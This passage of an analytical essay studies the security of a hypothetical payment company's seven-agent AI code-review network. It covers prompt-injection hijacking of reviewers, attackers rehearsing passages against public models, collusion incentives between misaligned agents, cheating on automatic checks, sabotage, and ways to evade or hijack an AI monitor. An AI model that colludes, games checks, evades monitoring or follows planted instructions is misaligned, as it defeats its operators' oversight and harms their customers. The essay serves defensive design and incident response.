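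A simulation in the same paper supports this reading. He and Yu resampled the validators' outcomes so that failures were equally correlated in both committees. With no correlation, the single-model committee approved 4.9% of unsafe changes and the mixed committee 0.1%. With complete correlation, the figures were 21.0% and 8.4%. Some of the mixed committee's advantage must therefore come from something other than less correlated failures, probably better models, vetoes and weighting. He and Yu designed the system and wrote the scenarios and labels themselves, so an independent test on real changes would be valuable.

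### Hijacking: protecting votes and protecting secrets

For hijacked agents, mixing models can make the network safer in one way and less safe in another. Suppose an attacker plants a passage in a code change, and each model has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to it. If all seven reviewers run the same model, the passage hijacks all of them or none, so the attacker wins the vote in 10% of cases.

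If the seven reviewers run different models with independent weaknesses, the attacker captures at least four of them, and so controls the vote, in only 0.27% of cases. That is about 37 times less often than if they all ran the same model. But the chance of capturing at least one reviewer is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, which is about five times as high as with a single model. If every reviewer holds the password for the customer database, one captured reviewer is enough to leak it.

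The table adds two intermediate mixes. The Byzantine protocol can tolerate at most two captured agents, and the second column gives the chance that the attacker captures more than two.

| How the seven agents divide among models | More than two captured | Majority captured | At least one captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model runs all 7 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three models run 3, 2 and 2 | 10.9% | 2.8% | 27% |
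| Four models run 2, 2, 2 and 1 | 5.2% | 2.8% | 34% |
| Seven models run 1 each | 2.6% | 0.27% | 52% |

With seven agents and f = 2, a network that uses three models is slightly more likely to exceed its fault bound than one that uses a single model. The model that runs three agents can exceed the bound by itself, and the other two can do so together. No model should therefore run more than f agents, which means the company needs at least four models.

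These figures assume that the models' weaknesses are independent, but text written to fool one model can also fool others. This may be common, since the planted instructions that Kavathekar and colleagues tested had some success against both closed and open models, and the attacks that Chu cites worked on coding agents from several companies. Neither result shows how often one passage fools four of seven models at once. Although He and Yu list instructions hidden in a proposed change among the threats to their validators, they did not measure how well such attacks carry over from one model to another.

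The next table therefore varies the amount of transfer. Each model still has a 10% chance of being vulnerable, but some passages fool all seven models, and the remaining vulnerabilities are independent across models.

| Passages that fool every model | Majority captured | At least one captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27% | 52% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 46% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 35% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If half of each model's vulnerabilities are shared by all the models (the 5% row), mixing them only halves the risk to the vote and still more than triples the risk to the password.

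An attacker can also buy access to the same public models and test passages privately until one works. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes thirty attempts has a 96% chance of finding a passage that works on a given model. The attacker can repeat this for each of the seven models and put all seven passages into one change. Mixing models greatly reduces the chance of joint failure when the causes are random, but it may only mean about seven times as much work for an attacker who can rehearse. The attack would probably be somewhat harder than this suggests, because the combined text would be longer and easier to notice, and a passage aimed at one model might alert another.

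The payment company can reduce the conflict between votes and secrets by keeping secrets from the reviewers. In He and Yu's design, validators have no login that can change the live system and no direct network connection. The control software supplies the data they need, and a filter removes keys and other sensitive details from their requests to outside models. A captured validator can still cast a wrong vote, but it has much less to leak and fewer ways to leak it. The company could then have seven models vote without adding seven routes to the customer database.

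### Misalignment: different training and different goals

Mixing developers protects against misalignment only if their training produces different goals. Some unwanted goals are probably confined to one developer's models. If only C's developer rewarded fast approvals, other developers' models are less likely to share C's preference. The company could let C's model run two of the seven agents and the protocol would tolerate both, but one accidental fault in another agent would then exceed the fault bound.

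But developers all want agents that finish tasks, and they often reward agents for passing automatic checks, so several models may learn to cheat when a task is impossible. In Anthropic's simulated companies, models from every developer tested sometimes took harmful actions, which suggests that switching developers does not remove the problem.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula is useful here if x is a situation and θ(x) is the share of models that misbehave in it. Almost no models might misbehave in an ordinary review, while half might in a review with an urgent deadline and broken tests, so several models would tend to misbehave in the same reviews. The company should test its mixed committee in the situations most likely to cause misbehavior.

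Agents with different goals can also help each other without any agreement if their goals favour the same action. C may want changes to go live quickly, while D, from another developer, wants to avoid long disputes with colleagues. Both have a reason to vote for a bad change on a busy day, even if neither knows what the other wants.

If the goals favour different actions, the agents would have to bargain. Suppose C would gain G from a deal with D, but would lose L if D reported the offer. On average, C benefits from making the offer only if the chance that D accepts is greater than L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, that chance must exceed 90%. If D is a copy of C, C can estimate D's answer from what it would do itself. A model from another developer may be harder to predict, so there is reason to expect less deliberate collusion in a mixed network. The company can strengthen this effect by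 making it easy to report offers and by acting on the reports. It would need to check them first, because a misaligned agent could falsely report an honest one.

All the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran OpenAI's models, so the attack does not show whether agents from competing developers would cooperate as readily.

Conflicting goals also cause problems, as the sabotage among Anthropic's Claude agents showed. Payment reviewers with opposing goals might expose each other's bad approvals, but they might also reject good changes to obstruct each other.

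## Finding the cause and repairing the network

Suppose a change that charges customers twice has gone live, and the payment company finds that agent C approved it. The right repair depends on why C approved it, and a single vote is weak evidence of the reason.

Suppose C accidentally approves 10% of bad changes, and in one bad change out of 1,000 an attacker plants a passage that makes every reviewer approve. If the company knows only that C approved a bad change, the chance that an attacker was responsible is about 1%. If all seven agents approved it, independent mistakes are a very unlikely explanation, because seven agents with C's error rate would all be wrong on only one bad change in 10 million. The errors almost certainly have a common cause, which could be a planted passage, a corrupted test database or a goal that all seven learned in training.

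### What signed logs can prove

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that keeps a tamper-evident log of each member's messages, inputs and outputs. Any member can request another's log and replay it through a reference copy of the software. If the replay produces messages that differ from the log, the member did not follow the protocol.

Contradictory signed votes are the clearest evidence against an agent, and PeerReview classes an agent that sends them as exposed. If an agent merely fails to reply, the others can only suspect it, since its message may be late, and they drop the suspicion once it responds. The others may suspect a correct agent for a while, but they never expose it, so lying agents can't frame it.

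Like Castro and Liskov's protocol, this method requires deterministic members, so the payment company would have to record each model's verdict as an outside input and replay only the ordinary software, which leaves the verdict itself unchecked. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Nobody can detect this error without other information, such as a second station's readings. Similarly, C's log can prove that C approved the change but not that the approval was wrong.

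A participant can also obey a protocol's rules while defeating its purpose. In a storage service where users choose how much space to contribute, PeerReview can't expose a user who contributes nothing unless the rules set a minimum. The payment company could similarly tighten its rules by having the test server sign its results and requiring a passing report for the current version. The log would then expose C for approving a change with yesterday's report, but it wouldn't show whether C had been careless, hijacked or misaligned.

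C's written reasoning might offer a clue to its motive. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes such reasoning as one of the best tools available for understanding an agent's decisions. The report also warns that the reasoning may not match the strategy the agent follows, so it is better treated as a lead than as proof.

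### Four tests on a suspect agent

If the company has saved everything C read, it can rerun the review, changing one condition at a time. The table shows what each cause should produce. These expectations come from reasoning about how the causes work, not from experiments.

| Test | One-off mistake | Corrupted test results | Planted instruction | Unwanted goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Error usually disappears | Error persists | Error usually persists | Error persists if the situation is the same |
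| Remove the suspect input | No consistent change | Error usually disappears | Error usually disappears | No change, unless the input brought out the goal |
| Replace the model | Error usually disappears | Error persists | Depends on whether the passage fools the new model | Error disappears, unless the new model shares the goal |
| Change what C stands to gain | No consistent change | No change | Usually no change | Vote changes, if the company has guessed the goal |

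Too few repeats can make a hijacking look like a passing glitch. If a planted passage fools C half the time, C will judge correctly in all three of three repeats 12.5% of the time, but in all ten of ten repeats only about 0.1% of the time. The company should also use the saved inputs instead of fetching them again, because the attacker may have cleaned up the web page in the meantime.

If C's vote changes when the company deletes a passage, the passage probably influenced C, but perhaps nobody planted it. An engineer's mistaken note that the refund problem was fixed could have the same effect. Deleting text may also remove details C needs, so the company should delete a harmless passage of similar length for comparison. An unchanged vote doesn't show that the passage is harmless, because C may have copied the instruction into its memory, where either copy is enough to mislead it.

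Replacing the model helps separate faults in the model from faults in its surroundings. If a second model also approves the bad change, the company should check the evidence that both received. If the second model rejects it, all three causes remain possible, since the first model could have had a blind spot, been easier to fool or had an unwanted goal. The test can also lead investigators to stop too early, because a new model may remove the symptom while the planted passage remains.

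To test C for an unwanted goal, the company could tell it in one run that fast approvals count in its favour, and in another that nobody measures speed. If C approves the change only when speed is rewarded, that suggests such a goal. But an honest agent's vote may also change, because without a deadline it may run more tests and make fewer mistakes. A hijacked agent's vote may change because its planted instruction applies only to urgent changes. A misaligned C may vote the same way in both runs if the company has guessed its goal wrongly or if C recognises the test.

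Reid and colleagues recommend a related check, which they call a honeypot evaluation. The evaluator tells the agent in its instructions that it is under evaluation in one run and that nobody is monitoring it in another, and keeps everything else the same. This shows whether the agent behaves differently when it believes it is being watched, but not what its goals are.

### How reliably investigators find the agent and the step

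All four tests require a suspect. Signed votes make one easy to identify, but when agents pass work to each other, an error may appear long after the mistake that caused it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts searched each log for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

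Language models did much worse at this task. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. On logs from automatically designed teams, a model that read the whole log at once found the right step less often than random guessing would. Accuracy at finding the step was close to zero on the longest logs, which had about 100 steps.

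The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. In one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the agent that caused the most failures. So a payment company might learn from a year of incidents which reviewer is weakest, even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any single incident.

AI investigators trace failures more accurately when they can see the agents' inputs and settings as well as their outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 220 failures with all three. An investigator that knew the correct answer to the task named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator also rerun the system from a suspected step and try alternatives, which is fairly close to the kind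 of testing proposed for C, raised its accuracy on the step only slightly, to 33.3%.

Chen and colleagues hold a later agent responsible for a mistake if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. This makes sense for a developer who wants to improve the system. But if a hijacked C writes a false report and an honest F fails to catch it, their definition would make F responsible, and replacing F would leave the attacker in control of C.

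*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) presents a method that identifies the step that caused a failure more often than the methods it was compared with, but finding the step is still much harder than finding the responsible agent. According to *ReCast* (October 2026), a newer dataset called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. Because the inserted error is known, researchers can train models on answers they are sure of, but the models may learn the wrong patterns from them.

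*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that methods for locating an agent's error sometimes score well by relying on artificial patterns in the test data. On one part of the dataset, models trained on the correct answers beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They had learned to rely on where the agent's reasoning stopped, and adding more reasoning after that point lowered their scores by up to 99 points. On another dataset, a simple classifier matched GPT-4.1 overall only because it did better on inserted errors; it did worse on natural ones. High scores on artificial failures are therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a real payment incident.

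*DeFA* (2026) notes that some failed runs have several acceptable attributions, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies that consider a single responsible step ill-defined in many cases. Reid and colleagues call the extreme case diffuse causation, in which many reasonable actions combine to cause harm. When all seven reviewers skip the refund tests because each expects another to run them, the company should repair the rule rather than any one agent.

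Even a correct attribution identifies only which agent made the mistake and when. Who&When Pro also labels 18 kinds of error, in areas such as planning, verification and coordination. But a verification error can come from an accident, an attacker or the agent's own goal, so the company can't choose a repair from the label alone.

### A monitor that has to be trusted

A company could also try to detect trouble while the network is running. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI monitor that represents the network as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as edges. A static graph holds every interaction the design allows, and a second graph records the interactions that occur.

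The monitor looks for problems at three levels. It first checks whether the final output violates the task. It then tries to trace the fault to one agent or tool, and if that fails, it looks for a chain of interactions that together caused the problem. It labels agents and messages separately, because a normal agent can receive a dangerous message. In the payment network, the monitor might notice that C called the refund tool during a code review, or that D's comment changed E's instructions. The monitor can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent.

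He and colleagues report that the monitor detected unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion in case studies of an email assistant and Microsoft's Magentic-One system. Two case studies are too few to show how often it would miss problems in other systems. It would probably be least able to detect a misaligned C that reads the usual files, calls the usual tools and approves a bad change, because every edge in the graph would look normal.

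The design also assumes that the monitor and its infrastructure remain uncompromised, which is a strong assumption for a language model that reads the same messages as the agents it monitors. A passage that fools the reviewers might fool the monitor too, and a monitor built on the reviewers' model could share their goal. Because the monitor can rewrite messages, hijacking it could be more useful to an attacker than hijacking any single reviewer. The payment company could reduce these risks by running the monitor on a different model and allowing it only to raise alerts. Ordinary software could check simple rules, such as which tools C may call.

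### Matching the repair to the cause

An accidental fault usually calls for a retry or a replacement. If C ran out of memory, the company can restart it, and if C's model can't judge currency conversion, another model should take over those reviews. A mistake that has spread to other agents takes more work to repair. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment called AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list. Replacing o3 would not have solved the problem while the file was still there.

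For a hijacked agent, the order of the repairs matters:

1. The company suspends C and any agents that C has started, cuts off their tools, and saves their logs and memory.
2. It changes every password and key that C could use.
3. It finds and removes the planted text. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, which attaches a label of origin to each piece of data and carries that label through every later step, so the company can see which other agents the text reached.
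4. It restores the memory of every affected agent from a copy made before the text arrived.
5. It restarts the agents.

A scheduled restart by itself skips the third step. Saving the evidence comes early because repairs can destroy it, as happened when OpenAI replaced the repository its agents had used as a message board.

A misaligned model needs retraining, or the company has to withdraw every copy, including those in other departments that have caused no trouble yet. If the misaligned goal appears only in certain situations, the company may be able to avoid those situations for a while, for example by never asking agents to approve a change whose tests will not run. Few companies can retrain a model that belongs to an outside developer, so most would have to switch to another model. A developer that retrains the model should not reward agents for avoiding the monitor's alerts. Reid and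 colleagues advise keeping monitoring scores out of training, because training on them could teach agents to evade oversight.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Some wrong repairs only waste time, but others weaken the network. Suppose C and D run a misaligned model that wants bad changes to go live, and the other five agents are honest and each independently miss 10% of bad changes. With a quorum of five, at least three of the honest agents must miss a bad change for it to pass, which happens in 0.86% of cases. The company decides that C and D are merely careless and, for safety, adds three reviewers that run the same model.

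The network now has ten agents and can tolerate three Byzantine ones with a quorum of seven, but five of its agents are misaligned. A bad change passes if at least two of the five honest agents approve it by mistake, which happens in 8.1% of cases. The extra reviewers have made a bad approval more than nine times as likely.

Retraining is the wrong response to a poisoned document. Suppose a passage in a software library's documentation hijacks each of the seven reviewers half the time, and the company believes the model is misaligned. It spends weeks retraining the model, which happens to reduce the passage's success rate to 20%, but leaves the documentation unchanged. The chance that the passage hijacks at least three agents in one review, exceeding the fault bound, falls from 77% to 15%. Over ten reviews that use the library, the chance that this happens at least once is still 80%, assuming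 that agents respond independently of one another and across reviews. Deleting the passage would have eliminated the risk from it.

The company could also expel the wrong agents. Suppose D and E are hijacked, but the company blames the honest agents A and B. The remaining five agents can tolerate only one Byzantine member, with a quorum of four. D and E can now block every decision by staying silent, because only three honest agents are left. If they vote for a bad change instead, mistaken approval from two honest agents is enough to pass it. The chance of this happening is 2.8%, compared with 0.86% before the expulsion.

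Reducing the quorum to three so that decisions can continue would be worse. Two quorums might then share only D, so the network could record contradictory decisions.

Such mistakes would be likely with current attribution methods. If an investigator names the right agent 65.9% of the time, and the company expels one agent after each of two unrelated incidents, it has about a 57% chance of expelling at least one wrong agent. The company should therefore suspend agents on suspicion and expel them only with stronger evidence. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, aims to settle cases in which two members accuse each other. Contradictory signatures are strong enough evidence to settle such a dispute, unlike one agent's opinion of another's code review.

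Replacing a suspended agent promptly is also safer than shrinking the network. If a seven-agent network suspends two agents and keeps its quorum of five, all five remaining agents must vote, so one crash stops the network.

### When several organisations run the agents

So far, one company has been able to inspect and repair every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers by which rules all the interacting agents share, and who can act depends on the tier.

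Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. It can combine their logs, cancel their tool access, roll back their work and test the whole network. It may still depend on the model's developer for retraining.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. Suppose the payment company runs A, B and C, its bank runs D and E, and a card processor runs F and G. If D approves a bad change, the payment company can see the vote but not D's memory or the documents it read. Only the bank can clean that memory or change D's credentials, and it may not want to admit that D was hijacked. In *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel described this conflict in systems where each administrator controls only local machines and may compete with the others.

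Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree on their response before an incident. The agreement can require them to report failures, test their agents together and follow a joint plan when data leaks. A shared platform can provide verifiable identities and a tamper-evident log, to which each organisation adds signed records of its own agents' actions. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it commits the organisation to what it reported. The platform can also delay transactions, which matters because one organisation can't reverse a payment by itself once another has acted on it.

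In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure without a common authority. The payment company can repair its own agents and refuse contact with others, but it has no right to inspect an unknown agent and may never learn who runs it, so it has to treat every unknown agent as a possible attacker, whatever the cause of its behaviour. Blocking an agent may not help for long, because one without a persistent identity can return under a new name.

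A company can also be in a different tier than it expects. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers or suppliers may end up dealing with their agents. If the engineers who submit payment changes work for an outside supplier and start using coding agents, the seven reviewers join a larger network, and the payment company can repair only its own part.
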